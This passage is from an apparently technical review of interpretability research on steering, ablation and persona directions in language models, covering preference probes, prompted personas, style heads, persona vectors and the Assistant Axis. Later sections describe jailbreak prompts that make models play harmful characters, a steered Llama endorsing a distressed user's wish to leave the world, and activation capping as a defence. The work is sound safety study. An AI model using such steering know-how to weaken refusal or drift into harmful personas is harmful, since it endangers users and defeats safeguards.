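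Another experiment shows that the model stores its choice in a form other than utility. The researchers ran the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the activations at the closing token of the user's turn into the original run. Copying at all layers reversed the choice in 57% of cases. In a smaller follow-up, copying reversed 84% of choices when the two prompts contained the same tasks and 31% when the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks. Part of what the model stores at this token is therefore something like "choose the second task", whatever that task is. Once the model has stored this, removing information about how much it favours each task may no longer change the choice, although this can't explain why ablation at layer 23 also failed.

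Even if the choice is spread over many directions, it is hard to see why removing a random direction, as in the control, should disturb it more than removing a direction that predicts it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that removing a random direction can disrupt some of the directions the model uses. But this model's residual stream has 5,376 entries, so a random direction overlaps very little with any small set of directions. If the model used 100 directions for its choice, on average only about 2% (100/5,376) of a random direction's squared length would lie in the space they span.

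They also mention a weaker interpretation, that removing any one of 5,376 dimensions is too small an edit to matter. The random control counts against this too, because removing one random dimension did change choices. Refusal does as well, because removing one dimension is enough to change it.

### A good handle for a variable the model reads elsewhere

The vector came from a probe, which suggests another explanation. A probe's weights are fitted to read a quantity as accurately as possible. They often differ from the direction that represents the quantity, because they also have to cancel out whatever interferes with the reading.

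Suppose that a task's utility u adds to the activation along (1, 0), and that an unrelated property n, such as the task's length, adds to it along (3, 1). The activation is then (u + 3n, n). The ideal probe is w = (1, −3), because

(u + 3n) − 3n = u

Now suppose that the model simply chooses the task whose first entry is larger. Take two tasks with utilities 2 and 1, both with n = 1:

| Edit | First task | Second task | Choice |
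|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 1) | (4, 1) | First |
| Remove w | (4.8, 1.6) | (3.9, 1.3) | First |
| Steer against the first task and towards the second | (4.4, 2.9) | (4.6, −0.9) | Second |

After ablation, the probe predicts zero for both tasks, but their first entries barely change and the choice stays the same. Steering along w can still change the choice, even though the model hardly depends on w, because w has a small component along the first entry and a strong enough push makes up for its size. The push here has length 2, while the tasks' own components along w were only 0.63 and 0.32.

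Removing the direction (1, 0) would set the first entry to zero for both tasks and destroy the preference. If n has the same average for tasks the model likes and tasks it dislikes, the difference of means points in exactly this direction.

No one has tested this explanation directly in Gemma, but two of Gilg and colleagues' results fit it. A new probe could still predict utilities after they removed the old probe's direction, so much of the linear information about utility remained. Probes trained on different personas could also partly predict the other personas' preferences, although the average cosine similarity between the probes' weights was only 0.09. However, they warn that probes with very different weights can read the same feature.

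The number of edited layers may also matter. Gilg and colleagues name layers 23, 25 and 32 in the ablation, and editing only some layers may do less than editing all of them, as it did with emergent misalignment. The probe's directions in early layers are also nearly perpendicular to those in layers 29 and above, so a single direction may not suit every layer.

### Why random directions did more

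A few enormous activation entries in Gemma may explain the random control, but nobody has tested this. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes these "massive activations", which occur in a few fixed dimensions and at only a few tokens, often the first. By the usual definition, they are larger than 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. In Gemma 3, some activations are too large for float16, a 16-bit number format whose largest value is 65,504.

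A random direction has some weight on every entry, including the enormous ones. If one entry has size M, removing a random direction typically changes each other entry by about M/5,376. Since M is at least 1,000 times the median, this change is at least about a fifth of the median entry. The preference vector may avoid this problem because, in the earlier write-up, the researcher rescaled every entry to have the same variance before training the probe. An entry that varies 1,000 times as much as another then needs only a thousandth of the weight to contribute equally, so the vector would have almost no weight on the most variable entries, and ablating it would barely change them.

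Some evidence counts against this idea. When Owen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero, the 4B version of Gemma 3 became far worse at predicting text, but the 1B and 12B versions hardly changed. They did not test the 27B version. Llama models also have massive activations, but in a later experiment, removing a random direction from every layer of Llama 3.3 70B had almost no effect on the one behaviour measured. To check the idea in Gemma, researchers could remove random directions that have no weight on the largest entries, or leave the first token unedited. If agreement rose to 0.98, the original random control would have measured damage to a few unusual entries and would be weak evidence about preferences.

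### Removing more directions at a time

Gilg and colleagues say that removing subspaces would help decide between their two interpretations. A researcher could remove the first probe's direction, then those of the first two, four, eight and so on, and compare each result with the effect of removing random subspaces that take out an equal amount of the activation.

A sharp fall in agreement after removing a few directions would suggest that the model represents its preferences in a small subspace with some redundancy. A slow, steady fall would suggest that the choice depends on many directions. If agreement fell only once the model also did worse on unrelated tasks, the experiment would have damaged the model without identifying a subspace specific to preferences. Agreement might also stay high even after no linear probe could predict the utilities, which would mean that the model was using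 information that linear probes can't detect.

A fall would still need careful interpretation, because the later probes seem to rely on a task's topic. Removing their directions could change a choice between a poem and a proof by making the two harder to tell apart. As with refusal, the researcher would also have to try better single directions first.

### A response mode that ablation does reduce

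Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, studied another choice, whether Llama 3.3 70B answers a request or asks a clarifying question first. He used 100 requests that conflict mildly with the values models usually learn, such as asking for a message with an unkind premise. The model asked a question first for 42 of them.

He computed a difference of means at layer 40, between requests that led to a question and all the others, at the last token before the answer. Half of the requests served to find the direction and the other half to test it. Adding the direction at increasing strengths gave these rates:

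| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a question | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

Injecting the direction raised the rate of the behaviour from 40% to 86%. The paper's summary gives the range as 0% to 86%, but the 0% comes from pushing against the direction. The strongest push was about as large as a typical activation at that layer, so it was also much larger relative to the activations than the one in Gemma.

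Jalal-Kamali then removed the direction at all 80 layers, and the number of questions fell from 21 to 9 out of 50. When he swapped the two halves and repeated the experiment, it fell from 23 to 5. With a random direction, the counts were 19 and 23, even though removing it changed the wording of most answers. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so neither was likely to be an accident of the sample.

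The direction is thus sufficient but only partly necessary, since about a third of the questions remained without it. It may also represent more than a habit of asking. A probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had not written any of the answers, predicted them with 72% accuracy, compared with 87% for the 70B model, so some of the signal probably comes from how ambiguous the request is.

### Removing a response to the user's identity

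Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, removed a model's response to hints about who the user is. They wrote matched conversations with and without hints, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration, and ended each one by asking for five films. The hints made some models recommend more films associated with the group hinted at. To find the direction, the researchers took the average difference between the activations with and without hints, then removed its overlap with a second attribute, such as age.

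Their edit has an adjustable strength α:

h′ = h − α (h·d) d

With α = 1, this is ordinary ablation. The headline results use α = 5, which turns a component of 1 along d into −4, pushing the model well past neutral. In Qwen3 8B, α = 5 lowered the share of films associated with race by 0.128 in one set of conversations and 0.092 in another, while ordinary ablation lowered it by 0.059 and 0.019. For lists of five films, a fall of 0.059 means about one fewer such film in every three or four lists.

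Yan and colleagues also used a stricter random control than most studies, in which the random edit changed each activation by as much as the real one did. At α = 1, this control raised the share slightly, by 0.009 and 0.005, so the reductions were specific to the direction. But across three models and 18 combinations of attributes, the targeted content fell significantly in only seven, even with the best strength for each, and in only three with ordinary ablation. The researchers did not check whether a probe could still detect the user's group after the edit.

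### What separates the three cases

| Study | How the researchers found the direction | Layers edited | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilg and colleagues | Probe weights | One or more | 1% to 2% of choices changed |
| Jalal-Kamali | Difference of means | All 80 | Questions fell from 44% to 14% |
| Yan and colleagues, race in Qwen3 8B | Difference of means | A few | Share of films fell by 0.059 and 0.019 |

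Timing can't fully explain why ablation works on some behaviors and not others. Refusal seems to suit ablation because the first few tokens determine whether the model refuses, and the same is true of asking a clarifying question. But in the earlier write-up, Gemma had to begin its answer with "Task A:" or "Task B:", so it also chose at the very start, and removing the direction still failed to change its choices.

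The method used to find the direction is a better candidate explanation. Both studies in which removal worked used a difference of means, which follows how activations shift with the behaviour, while the preference vector came from a probe. Jalal-Kamali also tried a direction from a regularised fit, which is closer to Gilg and colleagues' method. It separated the two kinds of request about as well as the difference of means did, but versions fitted to the two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of only 0.29. He does not report ablating it. The three studies also differ in model, behaviour and layers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the method.

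An experiment on Gemma could test why the original ablation left the model's choices unchanged. Researchers could average the activations for the tasks with the highest utilities, do the same for those with the lowest, and remove the difference between the two averages at every layer. If choices then moved towards chance while unrelated abilities held up, the original ablation would have failed because it removed the direction a probe had learned. If choices stayed the same, the case that they depend on many directions would be much stronger.

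## Personas set by a prompt: information spread over tokens, layers and heads

A prompt can change a model's persona without any training. Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, told Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks, although it gives the right answer without the instruction. Kauvar traced part of the computation through the model's features. The words "preschool student" activated features for young children, then features for role-playing as a child, and these strengthened a feature for not knowing the answer. Strengthening one feature for child speech at every token was enough to make the model claim to be five years old. The experiment is preliminary and covers a single prompt.

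Unlike a persona created by fine-tuning, a persona set by a prompt has a description that stays in the conversation. The model can draw on that description again for every token it writes, so removing the persona from one place may have very little effect.

### Adding a persona to a task

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied prompts such as "As a senior software engineer, review this design" in three small models with up to 3 billion parameters. For each persona and task, Xu ran four prompts: a neutral persona with a neutral task, the persona alone, the task alone, and both together. If h is the activation at one token and layer, then

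persona effect: Δ_X = h(persona alone) − h(neutral)

task effect: Δ_Y = h(task alone) − h(neutral)

prediction for both: h(neutral) + Δ_X + Δ_Y

Xu then replaced the real activation at the last token of the combined prompt with the predicted one, and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions for the next ten tokens changed. KL divergence is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. For 12 combinations in Gemma 2 2B, with personas such as Yoda and Karl Marx, the median divergence was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10, 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18.

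Longer persona descriptions gave similar results. At layer 14, the actual shift from the neutral prompt had a median cosine of 0.82 with the sum of the persona and task effects, so the two effects nearly add up. They are also largely separate, with a cosine of only 0.17 between them.

A low divergence can mean that the prediction was accurate or that the model hardly depends on that one activation. The persona text was still in the prompt, so even a poor substitute might have barely changed the output. Xu doesn't report the divergence for a deliberately wrong activation in the same place, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

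### Removing or inserting the persona at one token

Xu's behavioural test suggests that the activation at the last prompt token matters fairly little. For each of eight longer personas, Xu listed typical words, such as "scalability" for the engineer and "diagnosis" for the doctor, and counted them in 80-token answers. Xu made all edits at this token, at layer 14.

| Prompt and edit | Answers with a persona word | Different persona words per answer |
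|---|---|---|
| Persona text, no edit | 16 of 24 | 1.21 |
| Persona text, predicted activation inserted | 14 of 24 | 0.92 |
| Persona text, persona effect subtracted | 15 of 24 | 0.96 |
| No persona text | 1 of 24 | 0.08 |

Subtracting the persona effect left the persona words almost as common as before. Inserting the predicted activation, which includes the persona effect, had about the same result. The test therefore can't confirm that the prediction preserves the persona.

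Xu also tried the reverse, inserting the persona into a prompt that began "As a thoughtful person". With no edit, the median divergence from the model's predictions under the full persona prompt was 3.05. Inserting the predicted activation lowered it by only about 7%, to 2.84, and inserting the true activation from the persona prompt lowered it by only about 13%, to 2.64.

Inserting the prediction at more layers didn't help. With three layers the divergence was 2.81, and with nine it was 3.01, almost as high as with no edit. Xu suggests that setting the activation at many layers stops the later ones from building on what the earlier ones computed. For these detailed personas, the activation at this one token and layer was neither necessary nor sufficient, unlike most of the directions in earlier experiments, which were sufficient to produce a behaviour even when they weren't necessary for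 it.

### How later tokens recover the persona

Attention explains how both edits could fail. At each layer, an attention head multiplies every token's vector h_j by two matrices to get a key, k_j = W_K h_j, and a value, v_j = W_V h_j. It also computes a query q = W_Q h from the current token. The head's output is

o = Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j, with a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d_k)

where d_k is the number of entries in a key. The match between query and key determines how much attention a token gets, and the value determines what the head copies from it. The keys and values of earlier tokens are the stored results that the model reads at every new token, and engineers call this store the KV cache.

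Removing the persona from the last prompt token then works out as follows:

1. The model processes the persona text and stores its keys and values at every layer.
2. The researcher edits the last prompt token at layer 14. Tokens can only receive information from earlier tokens, so the stored keys and values of the persona text don't change.
3. The model writes the first word of its answer. At each layer, the heads attend to the persona text and copy information about the persona into the new token's vector.
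4. The same thing happens for every later word.

Suppose that one head gives 20% of its attention to the persona text and 5% to the last prompt token, and that the values at both contain 10 units of the persona. A new token then receives 0.20 × 10 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5 units. Removing the persona from the last prompt token leaves 2 units, and inserting it there in a prompt without the persona text provides 0.5. Both interventions are weak because most of the persona information reaches the new token directly from the persona text.

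All the information in the key-value cache is also in the residual stream. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026), six models wrote the same 30 tokens whether they used the cache or recomputed everything from the text. An edit to the residual stream at every token and layer therefore also reaches the persona text's keys and values. Ablation of the kind Arditi and colleagues used on refusal does this, but an edit to one token does not. Xu's removal result suggests that the location of an edit matters, but it leaves open whether ablating a persona direction at every token and layer would work.

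Xu infers the role of attention from the failed edits and didn't block attention to the persona text. Poonia and Jain offer more direct evidence, though from much simpler personas, in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025). They changed one word in the system prompt of Llama 3.2 1B, for example from "good student" to "bad student", and selected multiple-choice questions that the model got right under one persona and wrong under the other. They then copied activations from the correct run into the incorrect one.

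Copying had the largest effect in the first three MLP layers and in attention layers 9 to 11. In the first MLP layer, copying only at the persona word had nearly as much effect as copying at every token. It also changed how much attention some of the middle heads paid to that word. This suggests that early MLPs add information to the persona word's vector and middle heads then pass it on. However, the average probability of the correct answer differed by only 0.0027 between students with positive and negative descriptions.

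In a long conversation, the model's own answers can become a second source of the persona. *Fame Fades, Nature Remains* (2026) found that as a role-play continues, models rely more on what they have already written and less on what they learned about the character in training. After several turns, the persona might therefore survive even if a researcher removed its entire description from the prompt.

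### Can one token replace the persona text?

Inserting the true activation recovered little of the persona, but a different activation might recover more. Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove in *One Token Can Be Enough* that changing one existing token can sometimes give an attention head exactly the same output as adding a new prompt token.

Call the existing token n and the new one p. Adding p to the prompt adds a_p v_p to the top of the attention formula and a_p to the bottom. Editing n instead has the same effect if its new weight and value are

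a′ = a_n + a_p

v′ = (a_n v_n + a_p v_p) / (a_n + a_p)

because the edited token then contributes exactly as much as the two tokens would together. The edit has to set the weight and the value separately. This is possible if some direction changes the token's score with the query but leaves its value alone, and the theorem assumes that such a direction exists.

The true activation that Xu inserted need not satisfy these equations. Its original prompt included the persona text, so the activation didn't have to make up for the text's absence.

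The equations also depend on the query. Each later token has a different one, which changes a_n and a_p, so the same edit usually stops matching exactly. Zhu and Zhu show that the error is at most proportional to the query's distance from the queries that preserve the match. Longer prompts generally leave fewer such queries, so a description of several sentences is harder to imitate than one word. The theorem covers a single layer with the rest of the context fixed, and Zhu and Zhu don't claim that steering can reproduce a prompt's effect on the whole model.

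Ordinary steering vectors probably don't imitate prompts in this way. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out that changing the residual stream alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs all at once. But *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that refusal vectors in three models acted mainly through values and MLPs, and hardly at all through queries or keys.

Steering a single token can still have a lasting effect. Zhu and Zhu steered models for a short span starting at the last prompt token, sometimes only at that token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control that steering the whole answer gives, and did less damage to general ability. It also influenced the format of a final answer that came after reasoning. A brief edit changes the stored keys and values and the first words of the answer, and both affect what the model writes next.

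This is compatible with Xu's results because Zhu and Zhu could raise the strength of the intervention until a general behaviour appeared, whereas Xu inserted an activation at its natural strength and compared the model's predictions with those under a specific, detailed persona. The difference also helps explain why personas are easier to start than to stop. One strong intervention can set the tone of an answer, but removing the persona from one token leaves the persona text in the prompt.

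### Three empathy directions and the other 97%

Even at a single layer, a prompted persona can shift activations along many directions. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people seeking emotional support. They divided empathy into acknowledging the person's feelings, showing understanding of the situation, and asking questions to explore it. For each part, they computed the difference in mean activations between 100 replies that had it and 100 that lacked it. They did this for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and used layer 15 for their main results.

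Adding these vectors changed the intended scores in all three models, but it also changed the other scores. In Llama, adding the exploration vector raised the exploration score from 0.15 to 0.72 on a scale of 0 to 2 and lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by 0.225.

The researchers then gave the models ten personas, such as a cynical person, a psychotherapist and an engineer, and measured how the average activation shifted from that for a plain "person". The subspace spanned by the three empathy directions contained only 2.6% to 3.1% of the squared length of this shift, so the part inside the subspace was about 17% as long as the whole shift. Three random directions in 4,096 dimensions would contain about 0.07% of the squared length on average, so the overlap is small but well above chance.

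The empathy directions may still explain more than 3% of the change in empathy, because much of the shift in activations may come from the persona's changes to vocabulary and subject matter. The empathy scores are better evidence. The cynical persona lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by up to 0.74, but no persona changed the activations' cosine with the corresponding direction by more than 0.055. Steering Llama and Mistral along this direction moved the score and the cosine together. The personas therefore seem to change empathy mostly by means other than these directions. Some of the mismatch may come from the method, which took the directions from the last token of each reply but averaged the persona shifts over all its tokens.

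In the remaining 97% of the shift, the five directions of greatest variance accounted for 27% to 30% of the variance, compared with about 0.1% if it had been spread equally over all directions. A subspace computed from persona prompts could therefore capture much more of the shift than the empathy directions do. But removing those five directions as well would still leave about 70% of that variance, so a handful of directions is unlikely to contain the whole persona.

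We can't tell how much of this structure is specific to personas, since activations vary unevenly for any kind of text. Ha and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and don't claim to have found a mechanism. In a small behavioural check on one model, adding the vector for acknowledging feelings raised the score for three racial personas but did not close the gap between "black person" and "person".

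### Three heads that control style

Other experiments suggest that prompted personas depend on a few components. Izawa and colleagues studied six personas in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and a defeatist "loser". They computed a difference-of-means vector for each persona at every layer and compared the vectors' directions. The direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after the attention step of one layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), and then stayed stable.

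To find the heads responsible, the researchers took the dot product of each head's contribution with the persona vector of that layer's whole attention output. Three heads in each model scored highest for all six personas: heads 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama. The researchers call these Style Modulation Heads.

They then tested removal in Qwen, using a system prompt to set the persona. They zeroed the outputs of the high-scoring heads in layer 20, then those in layers 15 and 19. The judged strength of the persona fell sharply, while zeroing random heads had no such effect. Coherence and general knowledge stayed stable. They zeroed the heads at every token of the prompt and the answer, so these heads could no longer pass the persona to new tokens. Xu edited only one token, so the heads could still pass it on from others.

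Steering also worked well at the same heads. Izawa and colleagues varied the steering strength and calculated their average control over the persona while coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. This table gives three of the 24 comparisons, and higher scores are better in every row.

| Model and aim | Residual stream after MLP | Residual stream after attention | Three heads |
|---|---|---|---|
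| Qwen, add humour | 17.8 | 29.6 | 60.7 |
| Llama, add hallucination | 26.4 | 56.3 | 38.5 |
| Llama, suppress humour | 40.7 | 94.0 | 100.0 |

Steering the heads gave the best score in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. For every persona except hallucination, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within 0.5% even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent, so knowledge tests alone would not have revealed this damage.

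The researchers attribute the loss of coherence to off-target noise. The residual stream also carries information about facts, places and times, and some of it can end up in the difference of means. Steering then amplifies that information along with the persona. A vector computed from a single head's output should contain less unrelated information.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure the unrelated material directly. It also doesn't easily explain why steering after attention worked so much better than steering after the MLP. If both edits are in the same layer, the residual stream contains nearly the same accumulated information at both points. The layer's MLP may respond to an edit made before it in a way that keeps the text coherent, but the study doesn't test this.

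The three heads also control some personas less cleanly than others. All three exceptions in Llama came from adding the safety-related traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). When the researchers amplified such traits, steering the residual stream sometimes did less harm to knowledge and instruction-following than steering the heads. They conclude that harmful answers involve more than style and depend on circuits that partly overlap with those for reasoning and following instructions.

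### Features that personas share

Estimates of how much personas have in common depend on which features a study compares. *Persona Subgraphs* (Murugan, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare eight personas in Gemma 2 2B and found that the average Jaccard similarity between their features was 0.213. Jaccard similarity is the number of features that two personas share divided by the number that at least one of them uses. At 0.213, two personas that use 1,000 features each share about 350.

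Each persona had between 620 and 1,369 signature features, mostly in layers 21 to 24 of a 26-layer model. Amplifying these features changed the model's outputs as expected. But these layers are close to the output, so some of the features may represent the words a character is about to use rather than what makes it that character. Many features can also depend on the same few components earlier in the model, so removing a persona may not take hundreds of edits.

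*Many Are My Names* (2026) describes much more overlap between personas. Four role-play personas kept a substantial core of features associated with the default Assistant, including some for its identity and its habits of helping and reassuring the user. Characters in stories that the model wrote lacked this core. *The Assistant in Disguise*, a forum post with matching findings, reports that role-play personas diverge from the Assistant layer by layer, first in task processing and later in behaviour and style. These findings fit Murugan's result if the features that distinguish personas are concentrated in late layers.

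The post also describes features that make role-play more vivid and immersive. Steering against them brought back the Assistant's usual way of speaking. A researcher could therefore remove much of a character's voice without removing what the character shares with the Assistant.

### How a few heads can gather a scattered persona

The persona text may hold information at many tokens, while a few heads collect most of it and write it to the token the model is processing. Editing one token then has little effect because the heads still collect information from the others, but silencing the heads at every token blocks the main route for that information and has a large effect.

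*Tracing the Persona Circuit*, a 2026 ICML paper, describes a similar sequence in which the model first gathers clues about the requested character, then combines them into a stable intention, and finally turns that intention into words. The early MLPs that Poonia and Jain found would belong to the first stage, the heads that Izawa and colleagues found to the second, and Murugan's late features to the last. These studies used different models and personas, so the match is only suggestive.

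The paper also found that characters often drift back towards the Assistant when their persona is present but too weak to overcome the default. A persona might therefore appear in the text only above a certain strength. If that threshold were 3, halving a persona's strength from 8 to 4 would change nothing in the text, while halving it from 5 to 2.5 would bring back the Assistant.

Information about style may also be less spread out than information about content. Izawa and colleagues had a judge rate how humorous or evil answers were, and a few heads could plausibly pass on a general instruction such as "be funny". Xu counted words from particular professions. To produce these, a model may have to combine information from several parts of a description with what it knows about the job. *RSCE*, a method for replacing a long document with one averaged activation vector, adds a short block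 of explicit text for tasks that require precise facts. This is indirect evidence for the distinction between style and content, because the method deals with documents and not with characters.

Silencing the style heads while a model plays Xu's engineer or doctor would test this idea. If the tone disappeared but the technical words remained, style would depend on those heads much more than content does. If both disappeared, the heads would carry more of the persona than just its style.

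Even style seems less concentrated in larger models. Izawa and colleagues extended their analysis to Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B and found style heads in several attention layers. In Gemma, the persona direction also turned sharply more than once. Silencing the style heads in only one layer of such a model would probably leave those in other layers able to pass the persona on.

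## The Assistant Axis and persona vectors: directions entangled with refusal and general ability

Training builds the default Assistant into the model's weights, so unlike a prompted character, it needs no description in the conversation. Researchers have looked for directions behind this kind of lasting character using persona vectors, which each represent one trait, and the Assistant Axis, which measures how far a model is from its default character as a whole. Both steer behaviour well, but they overlap with refusal and with other traits, so steering with either tends to change something else too.

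### Subtracting a trait while the model answers

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors in a paper of that name. A persona vector is a difference of means for which a language model writes the contrast data. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used their pipeline to find vectors for ten traits in Qwen2.5 7B, two opposite traits for each of the Big Five dimensions of personality. It works as follows:

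1. Given a description of the trait, a strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts, 40 questions and a scoring guide. One prompt in each pair brings the trait out and the other suppresses it.
2. The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, while the researchers record its residual stream.
3. The vector is the average activation over answers that show the trait, minus the average over answers that don't.
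4. The researchers steer with the vector on the other half of the questions and keep the layer that works best, which was layer 20 here.

A judge model then scored the steered answers for the trait from 0 to 100. These are six of the ten traits:

| Trait | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 |
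| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 |

Subtracting the vectors lowered all ten traits, but only partly removed the ones the Assistant normally shows. The model kept about three quarters of its dependability score, whereas adding the careless vector at the same strength raised carelessness by 81 points. Adding an unusual trait was easier than removing a usual one. However, subtracting a fixed amount isn't ablation, and Feng and colleagues tested subtraction at only one strength.

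They also measured general ability, but the test shows little about how much subtraction harms it, because the model set its own steering strengths for each message. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 0.71 to 0.70 in Qwen2.5 7B and stayed at 0.64 in Llama 3.1 8B. But the strengths set for MMLU questions were close to zero, and the system applies no steering at strengths of 0.5 or less, so most of these answers probably involved no steering. A proper test would use the same strength for MMLU questions as for character questions. It would also need to check coherence, since Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU scores can hold steady while a model's text becomes incoherent.

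### Adding the trait during training

Chen, Arditi and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains. This is the reverse of Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, in which steering away from the persona during training apparently made the model learn to produce more of it. If the researcher adds the vector at every training step, training puts little pressure on the model to produce it itself, so the trait should disappear when the researcher stops adding the vector.

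Preventative steering should reduce a model's general ability less than subtraction does. Subtraction changes every activation while the model answers, even on a mathematics problem where sycophancy plays no part, and it also removes whatever else the vector contains. After preventative steering, the model answers with no edit to its activations, and training has had a chance to adjust the weights to the added vector. The model may still lose some ability, because it learned its task with the vector added and now answers without it.

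*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examines both methods with sycophancy and hallucination vectors, at strengths from 0 to 3. But it measures MMLU only for preventative steering, and it subtracts the vector from the original chat model rather than one trained on the trait data, so we can't tell from it which method reduces general ability more. A direct comparison would involve training two copies of a model on the same data, adding the vector to one during training and subtracting it from the other while it answers. Their MMLU scores could then be compared at strengths that reduce the trait equally.

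### 275 characters and one axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits, using three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Each model played 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, ghost and hive, and answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, for 1,200 answers per role. A judge sorted the answers into full role-play, partial role-play (the model still calls itself an AI) and no role-play. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the residual stream over the full role-play answers to get one vector and over the partial role-play answers to get another, leaving out any category with fewer than ten answers.

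They then ran principal component analysis on the 377 to 463 vectors from each model. In all three models, the first component had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the extreme of the reviewer and consultant end, but it was much nearer the middle on the next nine components.

The Assistant Axis itself is a difference of means:

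axis = average activation of the default Assistant − average of all full role-play vectors

At the middle layer of each model, the Assistant Axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal component. Lu and colleagues recommend this definition of the axis because the first component might represent something else in another model.

The axis explains only part of the variation between characters. It took 4 principal components to explain 70% of the variation in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component is the largest, so it explains at least 17.5% (70/4) in Gemma, about 9% in Qwen and about 4% in Llama. It explains less than 70% in all three models, and no single direction can explain more than it does, so more than 30% of the variation lies in directions other than the axis.

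The same characters also appear in a model without chat training. Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma the chat version's answers, and the first components of the two models had a cosine similarity of 0.93. Some of this similarity comes from the text itself, which was the same for both models. Steering is better evidence that the axis exists before chat training. Base models steered towards the Assistant end completed "My job is to" more often with supportive professions such as therapist, and less often with religious purposes.

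### Steering away from the Assistant

To see what replaces the Assistant, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to it, such as lawyer and debugger. Models usually play these roles while still saying they are AIs. The researchers asked questions such as "Where did you come from?" and steered the models away from the Assistant at a middle layer.

All three models became more likely to stop identifying as an AI. Qwen, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. Qwen mostly took on human personas and Gemma nonhuman ones, while Llama was split evenly between the two. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma spoke in a mystical, poetic style whatever the role, and Qwen eventually did too.

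These results don't show that the Assistant hides a harmful persona. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the models to play a harmful character, steering away from the Assistant raised the rate of harmful answers only slightly, though the rate was already between 65% and 89% without steering. Steering towards the Assistant lowered it considerably. In a separate test, Qwen first played a role and then received an unrelated harmful request. Harmful answers were rare when its first reply was near the Assistant end of the axis and more common when it was further away. The character also mattered, since Qwen gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, even though the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant.

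The main experiments in the paper steer along the axis or limit movement along it, but none ablates it, so we don't know whether the axis is necessary for the Assistant. Steering the model far enough away from the Assistant along the axis displaces it, but ablation would set the component to zero, which may not correspond to any character. An affine ablation would be easier to interpret because it would set the component to its average over the role-playing characters, leaving the model's position on every other direction unchanged at that layer. If the model still behaved like the Assistant, those other directions would be enough to sustain it. Lu and colleagues doubt that a single linear direction captures the whole Assistant, and suggest that part of it may be in the weights without appearing explicitly in the activations.

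### A floor under the Assistant

Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, removes nothing. If v is the axis scaled to unit length and τ a chosen limit, then

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the component along the axis is above τ, the minimum is zero and the activation stays as it was. If it is below τ, the formula raises it to τ. Despite the name, the cap is a floor. With τ = 6, the edits compare as follows:

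| Original component | After ablation | After adding 4 units | After capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Capping and steering have the same effect on the activation that has drifted, but capping leaves the other one alone.

The researchers used 912,000 answers that the models had given as the Assistant or as other characters, and set the limit at the 25th percentile, which gave the best balance between safety and ability. The average Assistant answer was near this value, so the cap probably changes many ordinary answers slightly. Capping one layer wasn't enough. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the later part of each model.

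With these settings, the model gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to the jailbreak prompts, and its scores on four tests (following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence) did not fall overall. Some rose slightly. The researchers chose the settings by comparing these same results, so the balance may be somewhat worse on new data. The jailbreaks originally succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so a 60% cut would still leave about 26% to 35% of answers harmful. Holding the model near the Assistant on this axis therefore doesn't fully restore the Assistant's behaviour.

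Capping is more promising for conversations in which the user isn't trying to jailbreak the model. In conversations of up to 15 turns with a simulated user, models stayed close to the Assistant when discussing code or writing, but drifted away when discussing therapy or their own consciousness. In one conversation, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Llama recognised the distress. This is one example, and the user's messages were fixed in advance, so it doesn't show how a real conversation would have continued.

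### A compliant persona that stops refusal

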